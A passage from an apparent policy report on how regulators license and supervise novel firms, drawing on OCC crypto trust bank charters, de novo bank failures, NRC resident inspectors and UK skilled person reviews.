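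The OCC probably required too little of Anchorage before conversion. A firm that falls short of a preopening requirement loses money and time, but its customers are not yet exposed. Anchorage had to complete only four tasks before conversion: buying insurance against employee dishonesty, applying to join the Federal Reserve System, obtaining any other approvals and making sure that its directors owned the required shares. The OCC had also conditionally approved two other crypto trust banks in early 2021, Protego and Paxos. Neither met its conditions and opened, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *OCC grants Circle National Trust a bank license*. The gap between preliminary and final approval worked as intended for these two, because it kept them from opening without meeting their conditions.

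Anchorage's record is also better evidence about when to enforce a familiar rule than about whether officials can write good new ones for novel firms. Money-laundering controls are among the most settled parts of bank law, and the rules would have required a compliance officer even without the agreement. The real test of the clauses written for the novel business, such as the 180-day reserve, would be a crypto trust bank having to close quickly.

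### A licence granted with problems outstanding

Malta was among the first EU countries to license crypto firms under the EU's new rules. In July 2025 ESMA published a peer review of how the Maltese financial regulator had authorised one such firm. The reviewers were satisfied with the regulator's staffing and expertise, but found that it should have examined the application more thoroughly and that some material issues were still unresolved when it granted the licence. ESMA recommended that the regulator go back and assess them.

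Anchorage also opened with work unfinished, but the OCC had listed that work in an enforceable document with deadlines. A supervisor who leaves an issue open without such a document has to raise it again later, when the firm already has customers and less reason to hurry. The stakes were also higher in Malta's case, because a crypto firm licensed in one EU country may offer its services in all the others, whose regulators had to accept Malta's decision. The finding about staffing suggests that capable officials can still license a firm too early.

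### The charters approved since December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the OCC (2025) conditionally approved five more trust banks for digital assets. Two were new banks owned by the crypto companies Circle and Ripple. The other three, BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, were state trust companies that wanted to convert to national banks. According to a legal complaint described in National Law Review's *ICBA Sues OCC Over Crypto National Trust Bank Charters* (2026), the OCC had approved or conditionally approved 21 trust charters under the Trump administration by October 2026, at least 13 of them for crypto companies.

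The approval letters adapt the Anchorage terms into something close to a template. Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar. The OCC (2025) set its bank a minimum of $6.05 million in tier 1 capital, at least half of it liquid, plus 180 days of operating expenses, with no double counting. Those expenses are the ones that would arise in a distressed wind-down, so research and development, for example, can be left out. Circle's bank must give 60 days' notice of a significant change, twice Anchorage's notice period, and needs a non-objection throughout its first three years.

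The capital figure varies with the firm, and the OCC (2025) set it at $25 million for Fidelity's bank. The bank must also get a separate non-objection before it issues a stablecoin, and unlike most of the other conditions, this one has no three-year limit. The conditions in the Circle and Fidelity letters include neither a parent's promise of support nor a minimum share of independent directors. The promise may seem less urgent when the parent is rich, but independent directors still matter because a rich parent can also put its own interests ahead of the bank's.

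Circle had more to finish before opening than Anchorage did. It had to complete all its policies, including a robust anti-money-laundering programme, before requesting its preopening examination. It also needed the OCC's non-objection to the final design of its computer systems. This is partly because Circle was starting a new bank, while Anchorage was converting an existing company. But an existing company can be just as unprepared as a new one when it takes on a new business.

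Circle received final approval on 10 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Crypto Valley Journal says the bank will at first provide custody only for Circle and its affiliates, and may later take on some institutional clients and manage the USDC reserve. This is a sensible way to start, provided that someone reviews the conditions before the bank expands, since its $6.05 million in capital is tiny beside a stablecoin worth more than $73 billion. The bank would hold the reserve for others, so its capital isn't meant to cover losses on the reserve assets, but an operational mistake with that much money could easily cost more than the bank has.

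Ripple's final approval followed in October (The Block, *Ripple gains final OCC approval to launch national trust bank*, 2026), and Coinbase's on 6 November (The Paypers, *Coinbase gets OCC approval for national trust charter*, 2026). Only a handful of the new crypto applicants had full charters by then (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gets OCC’s Blessing to Launch Trust Bank*, 2026), so most of the conditions are too recent to have a track record.

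More charters also mean more work for the officials who enforce their terms. The OCC received 40 applications for new banks of all kinds in 18 months, compared with 48 in the 14 years to 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026). That is nearly eight times the earlier yearly rate. Each approval under the template brings three years of requests for non-objection, and officials with a long queue may stop reading them closely.

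### What community banks object to

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents small US banks, opposed several of these applications and sued the OCC on 2 October 2026. Its main argument rests on a 1978 law under which a national bank may limit itself to the operations of a trust company "and activities related thereto". The ICBA reads this as covering banks that act as fiduciaries, which manage property under a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Protego's proposed bank would run crypto custody, trading and lending platforms largely without that duty. The ICBA therefore argues that the OCC has invented a kind of bank that neither takes deposits nor acts as a fiduciary.

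The OCC replies that Congress wrote "trust company" in this provision and "fiduciary" elsewhere in the same Act, so the two should not mean the same thing. When it approved Circle, the OCC added that trust companies were already keeping property safe for customers in 1978, and that such accounts made up $1.6 trillion of the $6.8 trillion that uninsured national trust banks administered in September 2025. This is a good argument for plain custody. It applies less obviously to trading and lending platforms, which the OCC defends as activities related to custody, and a court will have to settle the dispute.

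The ICBA also complains of unequal treatment. Two of its members, each with under $2.5 billion in assets, say they spend more than $1.5 million a year on regulatory requirements, including deposit insurance and community lending rules that don't apply to uninsured trust banks. In the letter to Circle, the OCC responded that many such differences come from the framework Congress created. This is legally correct, but it doesn't make the competition fairer. The Block reports that the Digital Chamber, a crypto industry group, defends the charters by arguing that the firms have voluntarily submitted to federal supervision.

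The remaining objections concern safety more directly. Customers may see "national bank" in a firm's name and assume that the government insures their money, much as LCF's bondholders misread its authorisation. The ICBA also alleges that the OCC has not wound up an uninsured bank in nearly a century. The OCC replied in *Corporate Decision #1366* (2026), which gave Protego its second conditional approval, that it has a regulation for such closures, the capability to carry them out, and a dedicated unit of examiners with experience of novel activities. These help, but they don't show that the OCC could return crypto to thousands of customers during a market panic, although the 180-day reserve would give it some time.

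Protego is a hard case for the OCC because its first approval expired in 2023 after it failed to meet the opening requirements. The ICBA's complaint cites Protego's past financial difficulties, layoffs and disputes with suppliers. The OCC set Protego's minimum capital at $15 million, more than twice Circle's, and has again withheld final approval until it meets the preopening requirements. This is arguably how the system is meant to work, though examiners still have to judge the firm's management for themselves because a capital minimum can't make up for weak management.

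The OCC defended its ability to supervise Circle by citing years of experience "successfully supervising a crypto-native national trust bank". The only such bank at the time was Anchorage, which had spent about two-thirds of its time as a national bank under the consent order. Supervision can fairly be called successful when the supervisor finds a problem and sees it through to the end of an order. But the OCC's claim would be more reassuring if the agency had explained what it learned about writing the next set of conditions.

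### Restricted start-up licences

Regulators can also license a new firm in full but keep it very small at first. Since 2013 the UK has let new banks open under restrictions for up to a year while they finish building their systems, typically with a cap of £50,000 on total deposits. Monzo, an app-based bank, opened under these restrictions in August 2016, and regulators lifted them the following April. In July 2025 the FCA fined Monzo about £21 million for weak controls against financial crime between 2018 and 2020. Monzo had also signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers while under an FCA requirement not to accept any. The deposit cap had protected customers while Monzo was tiny, but the problems came from its growth after the cap was lifted.

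Australia introduced a similar licence in 2018, lasting up to two years with total deposits capped at A$2 million. Volt and Xinja both used it and won full licences in 2019. Xinja attracted deposits by paying interest before it had any income from loans, and it gave up banking at the end of 2020. Volt followed in 2022 after failing to raise enough capital. Both businesses failed in an orderly way, returning their customers' deposits. The Australian regulator tightened its approach in 2021, and a start-up must now launch both an income-earning product and a deposit product before it can have a full licence.

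## Planning the first years of supervision

Once a firm is licensed, the supervisor has to decide how much attention to give it, what to examine first and who should do the work. Examiner time is scarce, so extra hours spent on one firm usually mean fewer for other firms. For a novel firm, the supervisor also has to plan without a long record or similar firms to compare it with.

### How two agencies plan

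The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* handbook (2018, last amended in March 2025) starts with a basic profile of the bank, covering its structure, products, culture and risk appetite. Examiners then record the level and direction of seven kinds of risk: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic. For example, a bank's credit risk might be "moderate and increasing".

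The examiner in charge uses this assessment to write a supervisory strategy, which lists objectives, the activities that serve each objective, and the examiner days and experience they need. The strategy covers the next three supervisory cycles. A cycle is the 12 or 18 months within which the bank must have a full on-site examination. Examiners do some testing even in low-risk areas, in case the risk assessment is wrong. They discuss the strategy with the bank's managers and revise it during the cycle if the bank or the economy changes.

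New banks have a tighter schedule. After the preopening examination, the OCC visits within six months of opening and completes a full examination within a year. It then alternates interim and full examinations until it lifts the bank's de novo status, after at least three years. In the interim examinations, officials check whether the bank is meeting its charter conditions and following its business plan.

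The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, first puts each bank in one of four categories according to how much the bank could disrupt the UK financial system (PRA, 2023). A numerical score gives a provisional category, which supervisors review using their own judgement. They then weigh threats from the wider economy and the bank's business model against mitigating factors, such as good management, strong controls, capital and how easily the authorities could close the bank.

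The PRA judges how close each bank is to failure, on a scale from stage 1 (low risk) to stage 5 (already being wound up). The stage does not depend on the bank's importance, so a tiny bank can be at stage 4 while a huge one is at stage 1. As a bank moves up the scale, the PRA may ask for more reports, then limit its growth or require changes in its management.

Senior officials and reviewers from outside the team that supervises the bank challenge the assessment at a Periodic Summary Meeting, where they also agree the strategy. The PRA then writes to the bank about its main concerns and expects the bank to make a senior manager responsible for each one. On 1 March 2026 larger firms began moving from a yearly cycle to a two-year one. The Bank of England explained that supervisors' work plans already run over longer periods and that the change would save time for both supervisors and firms.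 This seems reasonable for a large, established bank, especially as supervisors can still call other meetings. Two years is too long for a novel firm, because its products and customers could be quite different by the next review.

A novel firm has no peers for the PRA to compare it with, but supervisors can still analyse its business model by asking how it makes money, how it funds itself and whether its forecasts are plausible.

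### How often new banks fail

The best evidence on how risky new firms are comes from ordinary banks. Lee and Yom (2016), in *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks*, followed 1,042 community banks that opened in the United States between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 133 of them (12.8 percent) had failed, compared with 4.9 percent of small established banks.

New banks tend to look safest just after they open. In Lee and Yom's sample, the typical bank started with capital worth about half of its assets or more, and it had few bad loans because borrowers had not had time to default. It more than doubled in size in its first year. As new banks grow, their capital ratios fall towards those of established banks, while their earnings often stay weaker for years. The banks that failed were, on average, 29 quarters old, or just over seven years.

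The finances of the new banks that failed began to deteriorate about three years before failure, which on average would be just over four years after they opened. Five years before failure, their median earnings ratio was higher than that of the new banks that survived or merged. An examiner who looked only at earnings in the second or third year might have mistaken some of the most dangerous banks for the best ones. But an examiner could have seen in their accounts that the banks that failed had put more of their money into construction and development loans and relied more on funding that could be withdrawn quickly.

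The difference in failure rates partly reflects when and where the new banks opened. Georgia and Florida accounted for 65 of the 133 failures, and many banks there had opened during a boom that ended in a severe recession. Lee and Yom cite earlier research which found that new banks opened well before the late-1980s crisis had failure patterns similar to those of established banks.

The study also excluded 299 other new institutions, mostly because they belonged to larger banking groups or didn't resemble community banks. It would probably have excluded a crypto bank too, so 12.8 percent isn't an estimate of how often novel firms fail. The timing is more likely to apply to them, since any firm can look healthy before its business has been through a bad year.

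The new banks made up 27 percent of all US bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3 percent of the cost, or $8.9 billion. The failure of one larger bank, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion. A supervisor who planned only by the likelihood of failure would have spent too much time on small new banks, so the size of the harm needs a separate score.

### Why the de novo period went from three years to seven and back

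A new bank must hold more capital and undergo more frequent examinations in its first years, called the de novo period. By late August 2009, 81 US banks had failed that year, more than a quarter of them chartered after 2000, according to American Banker's *New-Bank Probation Extended, Intensified*. On 28 August, the FDIC (2009) extended the de novo period from three years to seven for the state-chartered banks it supervises.

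The FDIC explained that most of the recent failures among young banks had occurred in their fourth to seventh years, after the period of closer supervision had ended. Some new banks had also changed their business plans without the controls to manage the extra risk. Under the new policy, the FDIC examined these banks every year through their seventh year. Before their third year ended, they had to submit new plans for years four to seven, and they needed the agency's approval for any material change. Subsidiaries of established bank holding companies were generally exempt.

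The FDIC restored the three-year period for new banks on 6 April 2016. In *De Novo Banks* (2016), the FDIC said it did so because banks were performing better and its supervision had become stronger and more forward-looking. JD Supra reports that the agency also cited new regulations and guidance for all the banks it supervised.

By then, few people were applying to start banks. The FDIC's chairman told Congress that it had received only 10 applications since January 2011, compared with more than 1,600 from 2000 to 2007 (Gruenberg (2016), in *De Novo Banks and Industrial Loan Companies*). The longer de novo period may have discouraged some applicants, but Gruenberg cited Federal Reserve research that attributed at least three-quarters of the fall in new charters to economic conditions, such as very low interest rates.

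The FDIC's reasons for the reversal don't really address the problem it had identified in 2009. Better economic conditions make failures rarer, but they don't make it safe to ease supervision once a bank is three years old. A paper by Lee and Yom, who were FDIC economists, is dated 7 April 2016, the day after the reversal. Its figures suggest that many troubled banks would still look healthy at that age. The change made little difference at first because there were so few new banks.

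Any fixed period of close supervision is rather arbitrary for a novel firm. The OCC can treat a bank as de novo for as long as it considers necessary, with a minimum of three years. This lets officials wait for an informative event, such as a downturn in the firm's market, before they supervise the firm less closely.

### Dividing 2,000 examiner hours

Suppose a supervisor has 2,000 examiner hours, roughly one person's working year, to divide among five small firms. These numbers are invented, and the OCC and PRA rely more on judgement than on a formula like this one.

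The supervisor scores each firm from 1 to 5 on the size of the harm it could cause, its inherent risk and the weakness of its controls, then multiplies the three scores to get the firm's points. Every firm gets 100 hours for basic checks. The supervisor divides the other 1,500 hours in proportion to points, which total 125 across all firms, so each point adds 12 hours. For example, Firm A has 30 points and gets 460 hours (100 + 30 × 12).

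| Firm (invented) | Harm | Inherent risk | Weakness of controls | Score | Hours if all scores are known | Hours if Firm E is novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 460 | 400 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | 532 | 460 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 388 | 340 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 196 | 180 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 424 | 620 |

Now suppose that Firm E is novel. The supervisor's best guess is still 3 on each measure, but each true score could be anything from 2 to 4. Firm E's total could therefore be as low as 8 (2 × 2 × 2), the same as the safest firm's, or as high as 64 (4 × 4 × 4), well above any other firm's.

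To find out, the supervisor reserves 250 hours for reducing uncertainty and assigns them all to Firm E, because the other firms' scores are known. That leaves 1,250 hours to share out by score, at 10 hours a point. Firm E gets 620 hours in total (100 + 27 × 10 + 250), and each of the other firms loses between 16 and 72 hours.

The supervisor should spend the reserved hours early in the year on questions whose answers would narrow the range. Examiners might ask how the firm makes money and who would be hurt if it failed suddenly, and test whether its controls work as described. At mid-year, the supervisor scores Firm E again and redistributes the remaining 875 hours, keeping 250 for basic checks. Firm E was due 185 hours in the second half. If it now scores 4 on every measure, it gets about 297 hours. If it scores 2 on every measure, it gets about 97 and the other firms share the rest.

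However, Firm B, which has the highest known score, loses 72 hours, and examiners might miss a problem there while they are learning about Firm E. The early work is worth that risk only if its results could change what the supervisor does next. The reserve should also shrink as officials come to understand Firm E, or the firm will keep getting extra scrutiny for being new when it no longer is. No formula gives the right size for the reserve, and 250 hours is a judgement.

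A planner who knows little about a firm may give it a 3 on everything. Firm E would then get 424 hours, the same as if officials knew it was average, and nobody would have time set aside to check whether it is.

Scoring the unknown as average can also understate the risk. If Firm E is equally likely to score 2 on all three measures or 4 on all three, its expected score is 36 (the average of 8 and 64), not 27. The expected score would be 27 if the measures varied independently, but they probably don't in a real novel firm, because people who don't understand how a business could go wrong will also struggle to design good controls for it.

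### Specialists or ordinary teams

Extra hours are of little use if the examiners don't understand the business. The Federal Reserve tried to solve this with its Novel Activities Supervision Program, which ran from August 2023 to August 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Creation of Novel Activities Supervision Program* (2023) applied it to banks of every size that the agency supervised, and gave it four areas to cover:

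- crypto activities, such as custody, lending against crypto and issuing stablecoins
- projects using distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies, that could significantly affect the financial system
- complex partnerships in which a technology company offers a bank's services to its own customers
- banks that concentrate on serving crypto companies or financial technology firms

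The last category covers banks that do ordinary business with unusual customers, as Silvergate did. An examiner who looked only for new products could easily overlook such a bank.

The specialists worked alongside each bank's existing supervisors, and the banks stayed in their existing portfolios. The Federal Reserve notified banks in writing if it planned to examine their novel activities under the program, and it monitored others that were still exploring such activities. It planned to use horizontal examinations and real-time data, and to consult academics and people in the industry. The specialists would add knowledge of the activity to the existing team's knowledge of the bank, and could compare how different banks handled the activity. For a firm without obvious peers, these comparisons may be the closest available substitute for a peer group.

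Critics objected as soon as the program began. Federal Financial Analytics' *Novel-Activity Supervision* (2023) criticized the Fed for not making clear whether, or how, supervision would differ from the attention that new activities were already assumed to get. In a letter to Fed chair Jerome Powell, reproduced by Vote Smart, House Republicans argued that the program would burden banks and help the Fed block crypto activities, eventually leading to a de facto ban. They also objected that the Fed had introduced it without public notice and comment.

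The accusation of a ban better fits another policy the Fed announced the same day, which required banks to obtain a supervisory non-objection before dealing in certain dollar tokens. The letter attacked both that policy and the program. The program added scrutiny but did not require banks to ask permission. Still, a bank might avoid a new activity to stay off the list for extra examinations, so the critics' concern about deterrence was reasonable. Michael Barr, then the Fed's top banking regulator, defended the program as a way to have the necessary expertise, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. He said that some banks had handled such business well, while others had got into trouble over money laundering or failed to meet their customers' withdrawals.

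On 15 August 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it was ending the program. It said it now understood these activities and their risks better and would return their supervision to the normal process. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Board Announces Sunset of Novel Activities Supervision Program* (2025), a law firm memo, found the decision consistent with other crypto-friendly policies that year. In March and April, for example, the federal bank regulators had said that banks no longer needed a non-objection before starting permitted crypto activities. The Fed may well have learned a lot in two years, but its announcement gave no examples, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision owed to learning rather than to the change in policy.

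Most criticism of the program's ending has been part of a wider argument about weaker supervision. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, made the general case for keeping supervision strong. Reg Report's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025) says that he objected to plans to cut the Fed's supervision staff by 30 percent by the end of 2026. Barr added that the Fed had needed nearly a decade after the financial crisis to build the capacity it was now losing. The Fed's reason for ending the program depends on ordinary teams being able to take over the specialists' knowledge, which they can't do if the specialists leave or the remaining examiners have no time to learn.

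Supervisors also have good reason not to rely on specialists for too long. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC from 2021 to 2025, warned in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that over-specialised staff harden the divisions within an agency and lock in its priorities. He would mix specialists with people who learn quickly across many subjects.

In a novel firm's first years, the best arrangement is probably to attach specialists to its ordinary supervisory team, as the Fed did. The agency can withdraw the specialists once the ordinary examiners can do the work alone. To test this, it could ask them to plan an examination without help and then have a specialist look for what they missed.

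### When the plan follows habit or size

A good first plan can become outdated if officials keep repeating it. Hsu describes supervisory planning as a yearly, bureaucratic exercise in which most priorities carry over from the previous cycle, with perhaps one added or removed. He thinks this worked reasonably well while banking changed slowly. Supervisors of a novel firm base their first-year priorities largely on its licence application, and the firm may have found different customers by the second year.

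Some priorities should carry over from year to year, because examiners have to check that a firm has fixed the problems they found. But it's easy to keep other priorities just because examiners already know how to test them. The OCC lets examiners revise a strategy at any time, but this helps only if someone notices a reason to. Hsu's essay proposes that agencies set priorities continuously and put more effort into discovering what has changed. It reports no trial results, and the approach could leave examiners constantly switching tasks. A more modest approach would be to require the team to justify each old priority every year and keep some hours free for new questions.

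Hsu also suggests saving full examinations for the bigger risks, because each can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. A dozen people working 40 hours a week would use 2,880 hours in six weeks, more than the whole budget in the example above. He would use automated checks for routine paperwork, and the bank's own risk reports and internal audits for medium risks. This would free up time, but officials would need to be careful about relying on a novel firm's own reports before testing them.

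Supervisors also often make the mistake of letting the size of a firm's balance sheet decide how often they examine it. A US national bank can go 18 months between full examinations if it has less than $3 billion in assets and meets several other tests, including good ratings and strong capital. A crypto custodian could easily pass the size test, since most of what it holds for customers isn't on its own balance sheet. Once its de novo period ended, it could go from two examinations a year to one every 18 months. The OCC can examine any bank more often than the rules require, but someone has to justify the extra hours.

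A firm's size can also affect who examines it. According to the OCC's handbook, generalists usually examine technology at community banks, while specialists generally handle the more complex midsize and large banks. This suits a small lender with standard software, but a small novel firm's technology may be its most dangerous part.

The PRA categorises banks by how much they could disrupt the financial system, considering their size, complexity and connections to others, and whether competitors could replace their services. A firm that could do great harm outside the financial system might therefore land in the lowest category. Credit unions make up most of that category. The PRA supervises them largely through automated alerts, and generally examines one individually only when its regulatory returns trigger an alert. This is efficient when trouble shows up in the returns, but regulators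 designed those returns for familiar businesses.

A fixed interval between examinations is riskiest when a firm is growing fast. A firm that doubles in size every year will be about 2.8 times as large after 18 months, and its growth may move it to a different supervisory team. For a novel firm, officials could set a maximum interval and bring the next examination forward if the firm launches a major product or its customer numbers double.

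## Gathering evidence: examiners, auditors and the firm's own staff

Once officials have planned what to examine, they need evidence the firm can't easily shape, even though most evidence comes from inside the firm.

### The main methods and how firms defeat them

Regular reports are the easiest evidence to collect. They show trends and let officials compare firms, but a firm can temporarily improve its figures for the reporting date. In 2010 the court-appointed examiner Anton Valukas described how the investment bank Lehman Brothers had used an accounting device called Repo 105 in the first half of 2008. It removed about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet at the end of each quarter and took them back days later. Officials can make this harder by asking for daily averages, or for figures on dates they choose afterwards.

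A live data feed from the firm's systems can reveal a sudden change within hours, and it gives the firm no reporting date to prepare for. But computers can only monitor what someone has already defined and standardised, and the firm usually controls what enters the feed. The firm can move an activity to a system the feed doesn't cover. With a novel firm, officials may also watch the wrong numbers, because nobody knows yet which ones predict trouble.

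Document requests let examiners read what employees told each other before they expected an official to see it. But a firm can interpret a request too literally, hide the important pages among thousands of others or keep sensitive discussions out of its records. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million in US penalties because its staff had discussed business on personal phones and WhatsApp without keeping the messages. An examiner who doesn't know what to request can start with lists of the firm's committees, internal audits and unresolved incidents.

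Interviews show why a firm made a decision and whether its staff disagreed about it, particularly when an examiner asks an engineer and a manager the same question. But firms can coach their staff or send a lawyer to sit in, and employees may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. It helps if employees can contact an official without asking a manager first.

On-site inspections show what people do, which may differ from what the procedures require. Their main weakness is that staff may get advance warning. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, federal investigators found that staff had alerted the miners underground when inspectors arrived. Massey had also recorded hazards in its internal books that it left out of the books inspectors saw. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to avoid being predictable. Its *Light-Water Reactor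 Inspection Program* (2026) calls for at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, with no regular pattern. It also gives watching the work priority over reading procedures and records.

A horizontal examination can show that one firm's practices differ from those of the others. It works badly if all the firms overlook the same problem, and the first firms examined may warn the rest. When a novel firm has no peers, examiners can still compare teams within the firm, for example by checking whether two product groups apply the same control in the same way.

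Supervisors also learn from a firm's auditors. The *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* reports that the UK regulator had to plan yearly meetings with the auditors of 38 firms that year, and that it met all of them. Auditors know a firm's books well, but their job is to check the accounts, and the main danger in a novel firm may lie elsewhere. They can also be deceived, as Wirecard's were.

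### Judging the process or testing the risk

Examiners can use these methods to judge how well a firm manages its risks, or to test the risks directly. In a bank, they might check whether a competent committee reviews large loans, or read the loan files themselves. The OCC begins with the bank's systems for identifying, measuring, monitoring and controlling risk. This takes less time than checking everything and leaves responsibility for the risk with the bank, but it can miss bad loans that a well-organized committee has approved.

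The British bank HBOS shows what can go wrong when supervisors rely too much on process. It lent heavily against commercial property and needed emergency funding from the Bank of England on 1 October 2008. The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) held the bank's board ultimately responsible. It also criticised their predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), for trusting senior managers and control functions too much and testing them too little. While the economy was strong, the FSA paid too little attention to the quality of the bank's loans and to its funding.

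According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, the FSA had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002, and a review by the accounting firm PwC confirmed them. In December 2004 the FSA found that the bank's risk department still lacked the influence it needed. These faults in the bank's processes should have led officials to examine the loans themselves. HBOS had either missed many of its risks or not fully understood them, so its own risk reports could not have given supervisors a complete account.

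The OCC's handbook sets out when examiners should verify a bank's records directly, or have a third party do it. The triggers include:

- important accounts that are significantly or repeatedly out of balance
- managers who restrict access to the books or whose conduct raises doubts about their integrity
- serious weaknesses in accounting, audit or controls that the bank hasn't corrected
- auditors who don't know about significant problems or can't explain them

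These are mostly signs of disorder or dishonesty. A novel firm may have honest managers and tidy records but misunderstand how its technology could fail. Its supervisor should therefore also test any claim the firm's safety depends on that no outsider has checked, even if nothing looks wrong.

Direct testing requires large samples when failures are rare. If a control fails in 5 percent of cases, an examiner needs a random sample of 59 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). If it fails in 1 percent of cases, the examiner needs 299. The NRC instead uses what it calls a "smart" sample, which concentrates on the equipment and activities that matter most for safety. A targeted sample can find serious problems with far less work, but it can't show how common they are. Targeting also depends on knowing where to look, and the NRC has detailed risk models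 of each plant to guide it. For a novel firm, examiners should probably draw some cases at random in case they are wrong about where the danger lies.

A firm can also cheat on a direct test if it knows the conditions in advance. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

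### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations its own employees at nuclear plants. Its predecessor tried the idea from 1974 to 1976, and the NRC assigned 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC wanted inspectors on site so that it could learn more about conditions in the plants, check the operators' work for itself and respond faster to accidents.

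Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed known problems. They also ask employees about safety concerns. The NRC assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. It had about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel plants and construction sites. Normally a site should not go more than three consecutive working days without a qualified inspector. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular subjects in more depth.

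An inspector who spends years at one plant learns to notice small changes, but may also start to accept its bad habits as normal or identify with its staff. The NRC has worried about this for decades, and Callan (1997) wrote to its commissioners about the trade-off in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*. The agency discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff. They must leave a site after 10 years, up from seven in 2022, and normally can't return as residents until they have spent at least four years elsewhere. The longer limit lets inspectors build more expertise and probably makes the job easier to fill, but it also gives them more time to start siding with the plant. At fuel plants, the NRC tries to offset this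 by sending each resident to inspect another site for at least a week a year (*Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program*, 2026).

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. It kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant but will do more inspections remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes reflected the industry's high level of safety (NRC, 2026). The NRC had found that some inspections took many hours and found very little.

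Security inspections are shrinking too. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that routine hours would fall from 287 a year to between 149 and 170 under the revisions. The NRC also runs mock attacks to test the guards at each plant. By 2028, plant operators will lead these drills and the NRC will observe, according to the article.

The NRC has 25 years of results under its current system, which is a reasonable basis for inspecting less. However, inspections that find little may still be useful if plants behave better because they expect to be inspected. A novel firm has no comparable record, so its supervisor can't justify starting at the level of inspection that nuclear plants now receive.

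### Outside experts paid by the firm

UK financial regulators can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The regulator sets the scope and the firm usually pays. In most cases the firm also proposes the expert and signs the contract, subject to the regulator's approval. The regulator can instead contract with the expert directly, in which case it considers the expert's skill, cost and conflicts of interest, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*.

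The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in 2025/26. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 of them, and the FCA in five. Twelve reviews covered financial crime and one covered technology. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £2.5 million each on average. The PRA commissioned 14 reviews, down from 28 the year before, at an estimated total cost of £7 million. The firms contracted with the experts in all 14.

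These reviews give a regulator skills its own staff lack, without using its budget. But the experts who carry them out are often accounting or consulting firms that want more work from the same clients. New York's financial regulator found that PwC, working under a similar arrangement, had removed a warning from a report to regulators about Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi after pressure from the bank. PwC agreed to pay $25 million in 2014. A conflicted expert can also weaken a report without lying, by choosing milder words or avoiding an awkward question.

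The UK's largest lesson comes from interest rate hedging products, which nine banks had mis-sold to small businesses. From 2012 the banks reviewed their past sales, and skilled persons had to agree to every offer or refusal of compensation. Swift (2021) examined the scheme for the FCA's non-executive directors in *Lessons Learned Review*. The FSA had checked each skilled person's competence and independence, and Swift thought they appeared to have done a great deal to hold the banks to account. One of them, for example, concluded that HSBC lacked an adequate process for handling customers' requests to suspend payments.

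Swift concluded that appointing skilled persons could not by itself ensure fair and consistent results. The banks made the first decision in each case, so a skilled person might accept a decision as reasonable even if they would have decided differently. The skilled persons sat silently in meetings between banks and customers, which did little to build customers' trust. Customers also could not appeal to an independent body. The FCA did not systematically check samples of the decisions, and mostly relied on the banks and skilled persons to raise problems.

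Swift wanted the experts to make the decisions in future schemes, at least as a starting point. The FCA disagreed, according to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2023). For a novel firm, the easier improvement would be for the regulator to contract with the expert directly and repeat some of the expert's checks. The regulators rarely contract with experts directly. The FCA did so for none of the eight reviews it commissioned between April and June 2026, and the PRA did so for one of four in the quarter to the end of May.

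Finding the right expertise is also a problem. One skilled person in the hedging scheme had to decline part of the work because it didn't know the relevant law, and a law firm took over. A regulator can replace an accountant with a lawyer fairly easily, but it may struggle to find anyone who understands a new technology and has never worked for the firm that developed it.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

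The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its checking, because it has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft and the manufacturer's staff know the design best. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under a system it joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed these engineers itself. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

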